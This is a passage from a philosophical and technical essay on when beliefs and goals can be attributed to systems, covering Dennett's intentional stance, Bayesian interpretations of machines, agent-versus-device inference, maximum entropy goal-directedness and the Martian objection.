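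The requirement is stronger if the beliefs must correspond to the system's internal states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) develops this idea. An observer chooses a hidden feature of the world and assigns each internal state of a machine a set of probabilities for the hypotheses about that feature. She also supplies a model of how likely each input is under each hypothesis. When an input moves the machine into a new state, the probabilities assigned to that state must be the ones that Bayes' rule produces from the old ones. The rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the input under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

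One of their examples is a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out whether the coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. She takes state 0 to mean a probability of 1/2 that the coin favours heads, +1 to mean 2/3, and +2 to mean 4/5. If the machine is at +1 and another head arrives, Bayes' rule gives odds of (2/3 × 2/3) to (1/3 × 1/3), or 4 to 1, that the coin favours heads. That is a probability of 4/5, which matches the machine's new state, +2.

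Other stories about the same machine fail, such as the story that it is estimating the coin's bias, having started with every possible bias equally likely. A reasoner doing that would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 after one head and no tails, but at about 0.505 after 51 heads and 50 tails. The machine is in state +1 in both cases, and one state can't stand for both beliefs. A machine that stored the two counts separately could be interpreted this way. If both machines only lit a lamp whenever heads were ahead, nobody could tell them apart from outside. So internal states can rule out a story that the behaviour allows.

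However, more than one story can fit the same machine. The difference-counting machine fits a coin with biases of three-quarters and one-quarter just as well, if the observer assigns different probabilities to the machine's states. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's internal dynamics can't settle which interpretation is correct, though they allow that a wider context might, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for. Their test doesn't involve the real environment either. If someone connected the machine to a turnstile instead of a coin, its "beliefs" about the coin would still be consistent, though wrong.

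In another respect, the test seems too strict. Suppose a machine with three states receives tosses of a coin that has either two heads or two tails. It starts undecided, and the first toss moves it permanently into a "two heads" or a "two tails" state. This machine passes the test. But if a fault sends it to a random state once in a billion steps, any state can follow any other on any input. Under the test, all three states must then stand for the same belief, and the machine can't learn anything. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states has only empty interpretations unless some of its transitions are strictly impossible, rather than just very rare. It is hard to believe that such a small fault could matter so much to whether a system learns. The test demands exact Bayesian reasoning. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning,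 but they don't supply them.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these interpretations with a principle from control theory, roughly that a controller which reliably cancels out a disturbance must contain a model of whatever produces it. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) extend the test from beliefs to action. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the true state of the world but receives evidence about it, and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. To pass, a machine must have internal states that stand for properly updated beliefs, and in each state its output must be the best action given that belief. Biehl and Virgo are therefore testing whether an interpretation is consistent with the machine's physical workings, whereas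 Dennett asks whether the intentional stance predicts well. They admit that their test assumes a great deal, since the observer must already know those workings.

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem with a published solution. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. It outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. At m = 0 it takes action 1, after which the world is equally likely to be in either state. Input 1 is three times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, so if it arrives next, a Bayesian reasoner would give state 1 a probability of 1/4, and the machine does move to m = 0.25. Because they designed the machine from the solution, we can't tell from it how often a machine built for another purpose would pass.

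The A-and-B device also passes if it has two internal states, one for each possible last input. The observer can say that somebody wants a particular answer at each step, that the input reveals which, and that the device earns a reward for giving it. The state that follows input 0 then represents certainty that A is the answer wanted, and A is the best output given that belief. This sounds more reasonable than a fear of eternal failure, but the observer can invent an equally contrived story for any deterministic machine. In that story, the world contains a hidden copy of the machine's own state, which changes with each input just as the machine's state does, and the reward goes to whatever output the machine gives in that state. The machine is then always certain of the hidden state, updates as Bayes' rule requires, and always takes the best action. Looking inside a deterministic machine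 rules out many stories about it, but not all.

Dennett places more weight on how richly a system is connected to the world. We say that a simple thermostat believes the room is too cold, but if we attached the same mechanism to other parts, it could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states could be about any of these. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and we also let it choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to find anything else the device could control without a change in its organisation, so fewer interpretations of its states remain. Dennett thinks that eventually only one is left in practice, "but never in principle".

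## How can one measure whether beliefs improve a prediction?

The beliefs attributed to the lectern fitted its behaviour perfectly but predicted nothing. An observer who wants evidence for attributing beliefs to a system has to compare that attribution with descriptions that don't mention beliefs. The attribution is supported only if it gives more accurate predictions than those descriptions on cases she didn't use to choose it.

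### Two systems and two models

Suppose an experimenter runs ten trials, placing food on the left in five and on the right in five, in a mixed order and in full view of the system. System A goes left every time, and System B goes to the food every time. The observer has two models. The position model predicts that the system goes left. According to the belief model, the system wants food, believes that the food is where it saw it, and goes there. Each model allows a 10 per cent chance of error on every trial, because otherwise a single error would rule it out.

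The position model correctly predicts System A's behaviour in all ten trials. The belief model does so only in the five trials with food on the left. For System B, the two models' results are reversed.

| | Probability under the position model | Probability under the belief model |
|---|---|---|
| **System A's record** | 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, about 0.000006 |
| **System B's record** | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, about 0.000006 | 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35 |

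The better model makes each record 9⁵, or 59,049, times as probable as the other model does. A and B are equally predictable, but by different models, and only B's record favours the belief model. This ratio depends partly on the chance of error the observer assumes. If she had assumed 1 per cent, it would have been about 9.5 billion.

She must also choose her models before she sees the results. A list of B's ten actual moves gives B's record a probability of 1, which is higher than either model gives it, but the list doesn't predict the eleventh trial. There are 1,024 possible lists of ten moves. If she had given each list an equal probability in advance, B's record would have had a probability of about 0.001. The belief model gives it a probability about 357 times as high.

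The comparison can also fail to separate the models. If the food is on the left in all ten trials, A and B behave identically, and both models give their records a probability of 0.35. More trials of the same kind won't help. B's earlier record is strong evidence against the position model, but it doesn't favour the belief model over the rule "approach the smell of food", because both predict the same move in every trial.

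### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a "device" by a rule that leads directly from its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. The same system can be described in both ways, and either description may be shorter. A stone's fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A neural network that plays go may only react to the position on the board, but its goal of winning is much easier to state than its rule, which is an enormous list of numbers.

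The observer starts with a prior, a set of weights that express how plausible she finds each model before seeing the evidence. Orseau and colleagues give the agent and device classes a prior probability of one half each, and divide each half among the models in that class. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent class and the device class give to the observed record, averaged over their models by weight. This average equals the product of a series of forecasts, each made from the earlier steps alone. A class therefore gains nothing from a model that the observer picks out afterwards.

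They tested the method on a triangle that the experimenter moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device model picked the next move based on the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent model had one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and it usually took a shortest route. Both kinds of model allowed for errors. The results, converted into odds, were as follows.

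| The triangle's path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | Agent, if goals can change | About 700 trillion to 1 |
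| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The path with a change of target shows how much the result can depend on the prior. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the evidence favours the device description by about a trillion to one, but if she allows occasional changes of goal, it favours the agent description by an even larger margin. Bennett's requirement that attributed desires stay fairly constant matters here too, because an observer who allowed a new goal at every step could make almost any path look purposeful.

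The random path shows that the better of two descriptions may still predict badly. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have made that record about 20 times as probable as the device class did. The odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device class predicted the path less badly than the agent class.

None of these results is evidence about beliefs in particular. The general method allows for agents that are uncertain about their environment and learn about it, but in the tests Orseau and colleagues worked out every agent's best moves from the true map. They compared pursuing a goal with following a rule, but did not compare true beliefs with false ones.

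### Do simple goals answer the challenge?

For any deterministic policy, some description of the system as an agent fits perfectly. McGregor and colleagues say the method of Orseau and colleagues is one that has to overcome this difficulty. The difficulty didn't arise in the grid tests because the four permitted goals didn't include "turn at every wall or fail forever". Anyone using a more general method needs a reason to discount such goals.

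One candidate is a prior that favours simplicity. Under the Solomonoff prior, a model whose description takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits reduce its weight about a thousandfold. A simplicity prior deals fairly well with both trivial stories. The story that a system must act exactly as it does contains the system's whole rule, so it has little or no advantage over the device description. The story that success is impossible is very short, but its predictions are no better than guessing.

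This method works less well when the observer allows every possible program. The device class then includes a program that plans for any given goal. If that program takes c bits, the device class can copy any agent model with c extra bits, so the agent class can never lead by more than a factor of 2^c. A short program can also turn any deterministic rule into the goal of following that rule, which limits the device class's lead in the same way. The result may then depend on the lengths of these two programs, which vary with the programming language the observer uses, however long she watches.

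Orseau and colleagues consider a different prior that also penalises long computations, including any planning a device does. Agent descriptions are still not penalised for planning, and the researchers warn that everything might therefore look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complex goals, for example a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This may give sensible answers, but they don't derive the factor of two.

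Simplicity helps even less in working out *which* goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's complete policy but not how well the person reasons. She must explain the policy with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any reward function can explain the policy if she chooses a suitable planner. She can say that the person wants nothing and has a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function, or that the person is rewarded for each action in the policy and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

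Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these empty explanations are among the simplest available. Every explanation that fits has to generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy, and the empty ones are barely more complex than it. A sensible explanation, with realistic wants and human biases, is likely to be more complex. An observer can't even use simplicity to tell whether System B wants food and is good at getting it or wants to avoid food and always chooses the worst means, because the two explanations are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal because the results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has fully defined what counts as reasonable. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about wants or reasoning that she can't deduce from behaviour.

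An observer can answer the challenge by preferring simple goals if she has already restricted the goals and the ways of pursuing them, as in the grid tests. She can then learn that a goal improves her forecasts. Without those restrictions, she can't use simplicity to work out what the system believes or wants.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't need comparison with a rival class of devices. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal is represented by a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.

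A system may pursue a goal well or badly, so the observer considers every level of average utility that it could achieve. For each level, she takes the policy that achieves it with as much randomness, or entropy, as possible, and so assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. These policies form the set she can use for prediction. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π is the score of the best predictor in the set:

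MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies in the set, and the sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information D depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the goal-based forecast, the second scores a random guess, and E_π averages the difference over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards cheese with probability 0.8. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, each policy in the set chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system picks the better action. The best predictor has β = log 2, which makes the odds of going towards the cheese 2 to ½, or 4 to 1, matching the mouse's. Its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 +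 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, and a random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69.

MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions D. A system that chooses completely at random scores zero, and one that follows the only optimal policy scores the maximum, which is about 6.93 for ten trials with two options each. If the goal is food, System B scores the maximum. System A scores zero for that goal because it finds the food only half the time, but it scores the maximum if the goal is to be on the left.

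The measure therefore depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be to perform exactly the actions it prescribes. They avoid this by letting the observer define goals over things other than the system's own actions, such as where the system ends up. This excludes the most obvious trivial explanations, but the observer has to decide what to exclude.

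They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and then four. The optimal policy's MEG for the environment's reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MEG fell overall because more policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing that goal. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore predicted its behaviour well.

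In another experiment, they made the policy act at random more and more often. When it did so a tenth of the time, its MEG was 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best utility function their search found. Both scores fell almost to zero as the behaviour became more random. The large initial gap may reflect the measure's assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, since these policies made mistakes regardless of how serious they were.

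Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that MEG gives odd results in extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, walking at random pursues it as well as any other policy. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is equally good at reaching the black hole. But in both cases all policies achieve the same utility, so MEG is zero, which seems right.

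Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in the usual trials all three goals predict the same run. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective property, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong, because once an observer has chosen the goals, the options and the trials, she doesn't decide how well each goal predicts the behaviour. But the score still depends on which goals she chose, and a high one doesn't rule out other goals that would have predicted the same behaviour.

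### Why a measure of goals is not a measure of belief

MEG uses the real effects of a system's actions, not the effects the system expects. Suppose a mouse wants cheese, watches an experimenter put it on one side, and always goes to that side. On a random half of the trials, the experimenter then secretly moves the cheese to the other side. The mouse's choice makes no difference to its chance of getting cheese, so its MEG for cheese is zero, even though it acts sensibly on its beliefs.

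If the experimenter moves the cheese on *every* trial, the mouse always goes to the wrong side and gets the maximum score of 0.69 per trial, because consistent failure scores the same as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score for failure negative. The misled mouse would then score −0.69, but so would a mouse that knew where the cheese was and avoided it.

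To measure how much beliefs improve a prediction, an observer would have to vary the attributed beliefs separately from the attributed goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the standard model of an agent as having a world-model, which includes the expected effects of actions, and a separate utility function. It treats finding definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure either in an AI system as an open problem.

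*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) reports on ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict simulated agents, including some with false beliefs, by observing them. In some trials two objects swapped places in the agent's view, and in others out of its view. The agent's beliefs about their positions changed only if it saw the swap, so after an unseen swap a forecast based on its beliefs could differ from one based on the true positions. ToMnet learned that agents can act on false beliefs. It could not infer the preferences of blind agents, because their behaviour didn't reveal them, so it relied on what it had learned about agents in general.

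*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for a system's abilities instead of its beliefs. It defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has, so failures due to inability don't count against the model. By this measure, most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing beliefs in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal. They trained a small separate network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the language model's internal activity. They treated this map as the model's belief about the grid, and checked whether each move would be optimal if the map were accurate.

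On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87% were optimal on the real grid, so the attributed beliefs predicted the moves slightly less well overall than the truth did. However, of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the map. This suggests that the model may sometimes have been acting sensibly on a false picture of the grid. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, so the 57.9% needs to be compared with the figure for such a map.

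Arghal and colleagues also think that limiting the map to one position each for the agent and the goal hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. This result is harder to interpret because allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

### Will the pattern continue in new situations?

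Even if the belief model has forecast a system's behaviour better than every rival so far, that success doesn't explain why it should keep working in situations unlike those already observed. The pendulum formula has the same limitation, since it is accurate only for small swings. But a physicist knows from the theory behind the formula that it will fail for wide swings, and roughly by how much. An observer who knows only that the belief model has worked has no comparable theory for predicting where it will fail.

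If the experimenter puts the food in a sealed jar while System B watches, the belief model predicts that B will go to the jar, and the smell rule doesn't. Both models fitted the ten earlier trials equally well, so those trials shouldn't change the observer's view of which is right. Her forecast for the jar depends entirely on how plausible she found each model before those trials.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures predictive success only in the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that testing systems under deliberate changes might separate true goals from "spurious" ones, which predict behaviour well only in familiar conditions.

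The difficulty remains even if the observer assumes that the system has beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent, and ask what its past behaviour reveals about how it will act in a new environment. They derive bounds on what it will do, and present these as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

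A defender of prediction through beliefs can reply that a good attribution must also forecast correctly in new situations, which makes the test harder and passing it more impressive. Experimenters can create such situations, as in outcome devaluation, where they make a food unattractive to an animal and see whether the animal still works to get it. But the stricter test doesn't explain why any system would pass it. To explain that, the observer needs to know something about what produces the behaviour, such as how the system works inside, or what evolution or training shaped it to do. A mouse's ancestors had to find food in many different places, which gives her some reason to expect the mouse to cope with a new one. If designers had trained a robot in a single room where the food always smelled, she would have much less reason to expect the robot to go to the sealed jar.

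## If a better physicist needs no talk of beliefs, are there still beliefs?

A thermostat turns a boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Someone who doesn't know how the thermostat works can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and believes the room is colder than that. An engineer doesn't need to suppose this, because she knows that the switch closes when its own temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and she can predict everything the device does from that rule. Dennett points out that even very clever engineers talk about wants and beliefs when they deal with something as complicated as a space probe, because they can't keep all its details in mind. That looks like a human weakness, and perhaps we attribute beliefs to one another only because of the same weakness.

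The American philosopher Robert Nozick turned this thought into an objection to Dennett. Suppose that Martians land who are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see clouds of particles, and they can calculate days ahead what ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They predict every human movement without attributing a belief to anyone. The objection then runs as follows:

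1. Suppose that a system has beliefs because attributing them lets an observer predict what she could not predict otherwise.
2. The Martians can predict us perfectly well without attributing beliefs.
3. So we have beliefs from our own point of view, but not from the Martians'.
4. But whether a person has beliefs can't depend on who is watching.
5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Dennett invited the objection by ruling out the lectern partly because people learned nothing new by attributing beliefs to it. What is new to people depends on what they already know. He agrees with step 4, and says it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He therefore rejects the supposition in step 1. In his view, a system is a believer if the intentional stance *would* predict its behaviour well, whether or not a particular observer needs it.

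The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is more vulnerable to the objection. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he imagines a program whose complete listing we have, and gives six reasons for still attributing beliefs to it. For example, we usually can't observe its present state directly, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and its beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing. McCarthy says that all six reflect limits on our ability to acquire and use knowledge, and the Martians have no such limits. But one of the six seems to apply even to them. Attributing beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish, and a Martian learns about only one case from each simulation, however fast he calculates.

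### What would the Martians miss?

Dennett's reply also appeals to generality. A stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have carried on just the same if he had dialled with his other hand or phrased the order differently, or if a colleague had made the call. Indefinitely many physical events would have had this effect, and their common feature is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares. Dennett compares the broker's call to a spark plug. Someone who doesn't realise that several different devices would work in the same socket hasn't understood the engine.

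A defender of the objection can answer that the Martians could calculate all this too, including, correctly, what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand. But they would then find, in their own physics, that a huge range of events with little in common as movements of particles all lead to the same result. A Martian who never mentions this makes no false predictions, but he leaves out a fact about the market that would hold even if everyone could calculate as well as he can.

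The broker's order doesn't show that this truth is about beliefs. A vending machine also responds in the same way to physically different events, since it accepts a dime whether the coin is shiny or worn and whether it goes in quickly or slowly. So the broker's order shows only that there are patterns at a coarser level than physics. Dennett's story of a forecasting contest makes a stronger case for bringing in beliefs.

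A Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her side of the conversation suggests that her caller will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to work out a great deal that the human knows nothing about. For instance, he must calculate that the car will brake at a junction five miles away in time to miss another car, and he cannot explain how the human succeeds without such calculations.

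The human doesn't need to work out what will happen at the junction, because the driver will deal with it himself. He wants to get home, so he will brake for other cars, go round a closed road, and perhaps try a second shop if the first has no wine. He could take many different routes and still end up in the same driveway. If Mrs Gardner had added that the shop by the station was shut, the human would have changed her forecast of the route but not of the arrival. Her forecast could be wrong, since he might forget the wine or have an accident, but Dennett rightly calls it a good bet.

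A member of an Oxford audience objected that the Martian could include the human in his calculations, so that he would predict her prediction and not be surprised by it. Dennett replies that the Martian would still be baffled. He would watch his own calculations spell out her sentence, as if on a Ouija board, and wonder how a machine so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true one. This may be wrong, because the Martian could trace the sounds in the kitchen back along the telephone line to the driver, and so explain why her sentence matches what the car does. But Dennett's argument depends only on the fact that a few overheard sentences were enough to forecast an event that the Martian forecast from the positions of an enormous number of particles, which is true whether or not the Martian is baffled.

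Dennett admits that his story has a flaw. A Martian who bets against a human already treats her as someone who believes her forecast and wants to win. Dennett suggests disguising her as a Martian, but he also concludes from the flaw that beings who observe, theorise and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. That may be true of Martians who make bets, but it doesn't help against Nozick's objection, which works equally well if the perfect predictor is just an enormous calculating machine.

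### Choosing one observer

We could also stop belief from varying with the observer by always using the same observer. The ideal interpreter in Byrne's formula is an idealised human being, so a Martian's verdict, or lack of one, would be irrelevant. Byrne uses a moral example to explain why such a formula needn't make the facts relative. Suppose something is good if and only if an ideally impartial human being would judge it good. If we mean human beings as they actually are, then someone from another society who disagrees is mistaken, and the moral facts would have been the same even if our judgements had been different.

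Belief would then depend on what an idealised human could find out, but Byrne argues that she would miss some beliefs. A creature might give off rays that confuse any human who tries to interpret it. In a more ordinary case, a woman out walking glimpses a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. She did believe for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead. If she had met a hunter just then, she would have told him, but she met nobody. An interpreter who knows only what she did can't tell that she had the belief. The interpreter would also need to know what she would have done in other circumstances, and people who interpret one another in everyday life lack that knowledge.

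### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines what the Martians miss without mentioning anybody's needs. He starts with six pictures, which he calls frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which gives five black squares, but it also changed some of the dots at random. This "noise" affected 25 per cent of the dots in frame A, 10 per cent in B, 25 in C, 1 in D, 33 in E and 50 in F. The squares are almost perfect in D and invisible in F.

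Suppose someone wants to send a friend an exact copy of a frame. She can always list the dots one by one, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. She can describe frame D more briefly as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

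The noise determines how much shorter the description can be. If each dot has a probability p of being changed, the most efficient record of which dots changed takes, on average,

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits.

| Noise | Dots changed, on average | Bits needed to record them | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
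| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to describe the squares, which uses up a little of the saving. At 33 per cent noise, the full description is still shorter than the bit map if she can describe the squares in fewer than 77 bits. At 50 per cent, it is slightly longer.

The words "whether or not anyone can concoct it" matter even in this small example. The obvious way to record the changes is to number the dots and list the ones that changed. Each number takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits for frame D but about 900 for frame B, which is no shorter than the bit map. A cleverer code needs only about 422 bits for B, so someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that B has no pattern. Calling the frame "B" and sending that single letter would not solve the problem, because the recipient would need a code book, and a system with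 a name for every possible frame of 900 dots needs names up to 900 bits long.

On this definition, an observer's limits affect which patterns she notices but not which ones exist. Dennett gives the example of writing each group of four dots in frame B as a single character. A reader could hardly tell the result from a random string, although the pattern is still there. The Martians, by contrast, can manage without the shorter description, but it is still shorter whether or not they need it.

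Byrne's rabbit example shows that the definition works for beliefs only if the data include what a person would have done in other circumstances. The walker's belief had no effect on what she did, so mentioning it can't shorten a description of her actual movements, but it can help shorten a description of what she would have done if she had met the hunter, or if a friend had asked her what she could see.

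### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett's definition allows the same data to contain more than one real pattern. Jones bets on the next dot using the simple pattern of squares, and expects to lose about a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. His method is much harder to calculate, but it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because he has time to make more bets. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much error and calculation a person will accept.

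Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella differently but agree about most of her beliefs and desires. Over the years each man is right about some things that the other gets wrong, and neither can find a way to improve his account by studying his mistakes. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. Even if one man predicts correctly whether she will kill herself, that doesn't settle the question, because each has also been wrong elsewhere and treated his errors as noise.

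This gives the observer back some of the choice that the definition had taken away. She can choose between two good interpretations, and on some questions there is then no single answer about what Ella believes. But she can't choose whether an interpretation predicts well. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers describe.

### A world where anyone can be a Martian

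In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, we are in the Martians' position. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off, and it moves forward in steps. At each step every cell follows one rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step.
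- Otherwise it is off at the next step.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and everything around them is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells just above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it turns back into a row.

Nothing in this world is hidden or random, and anyone with enough patience can predict any part of it perfectly by applying the rule. Mathematicians have proved that a suitable arrangement of cells could carry out any computation, including playing chess. A chess-playing arrangement might need about 10 trillion cells. Someone who looked at it without knowing what it was would see a faint glow. If she guessed that it was playing chess, she could predict its next move by looking for the best one. She would have to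 calculate the state of trillions of cells through perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps to make the same prediction from the rule. The quicker method can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and damage it.

The example also reveals a gap in Dennett's definition. The rule and the starting position together fix every later state of the grid exactly, so they already describe its history far more briefly than the bit map, which lists every state. If a description only had to be shorter than the bit map, physics would qualify, and we would have no reason to look for a chess player. Unlike physics, talk of beliefs leaves out nearly all the detail and predicts only the moves, so it needs very little information. The position on a chessboard fits into about 240 bits, while the state of the grid takes about 10 trillion. Those 240 bits are enough to forecast the moves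 whether or not a Martian cares about saving work.

The observer also has to know which arrangements of cells stand for which moves. If her code book could be as long and arbitrary as she liked, she could read a game of chess into television static. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. The system really has the pattern only if a short program can do the interpreting. A code book that names a move separately for every burst of static would fail this test. The criterion would make patterns depend less on an interpreter's ingenuity than they do in Dennett's account.

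The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that people, like the Martians, will do without talk of beliefs and desires, because neuroscience will find a far better pattern. Dennett agrees that a description of every neuron would predict some of what we now treat as noise. But the more detailed the description was, the closer it would come to a bit map of the brain, and the less useful it would be. He doesn't rule out a better general system than the intentional stance, though he offers to bet against it.

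So there can still be beliefs even if a physicist could predict what people do without referring to them. It doesn't follow that every real pattern is a pattern of beliefs. The five black squares and the swing of a pendulum are real patterns that don't involve beliefs. The thermostat is a harder case, because a description in terms of beliefs works, but so does a very simple one without them.

### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

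McCarthy thinks that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. We can credit a thermostat with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. For McCarthy, it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something if the claim expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if the claim helps somebody to understand, predict or repair the machine. Such claims are easiest to make about thermostats, whose structure we know, and most useful for things whose structure we mostly don't know. The distinction between legitimacy and usefulness gives McCarthy a better answer to Nozick than his six reasons do. The Martians would find it useless to attribute beliefs to us, but that wouldn't make the attributions false.

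Talk of beliefs can help people even with a very simple device. The instructions for one electric blanket warned customers that if they put the control on a radiator, it would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold. McCarthy prefers to consider mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. A thermostat may have a belief about the temperature without having beliefs about beliefs, a sense of humour or any other mental quality.

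Bennett thinks we can learn something from comparing a thermostat to a believer, but that the comparison is false if we take it literally. The rule about 66 and 70 degrees covers everything that talk of beliefs does, without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. When one simple mechanical account matches the belief account so exactly, he says, we should prefer the mechanical one.

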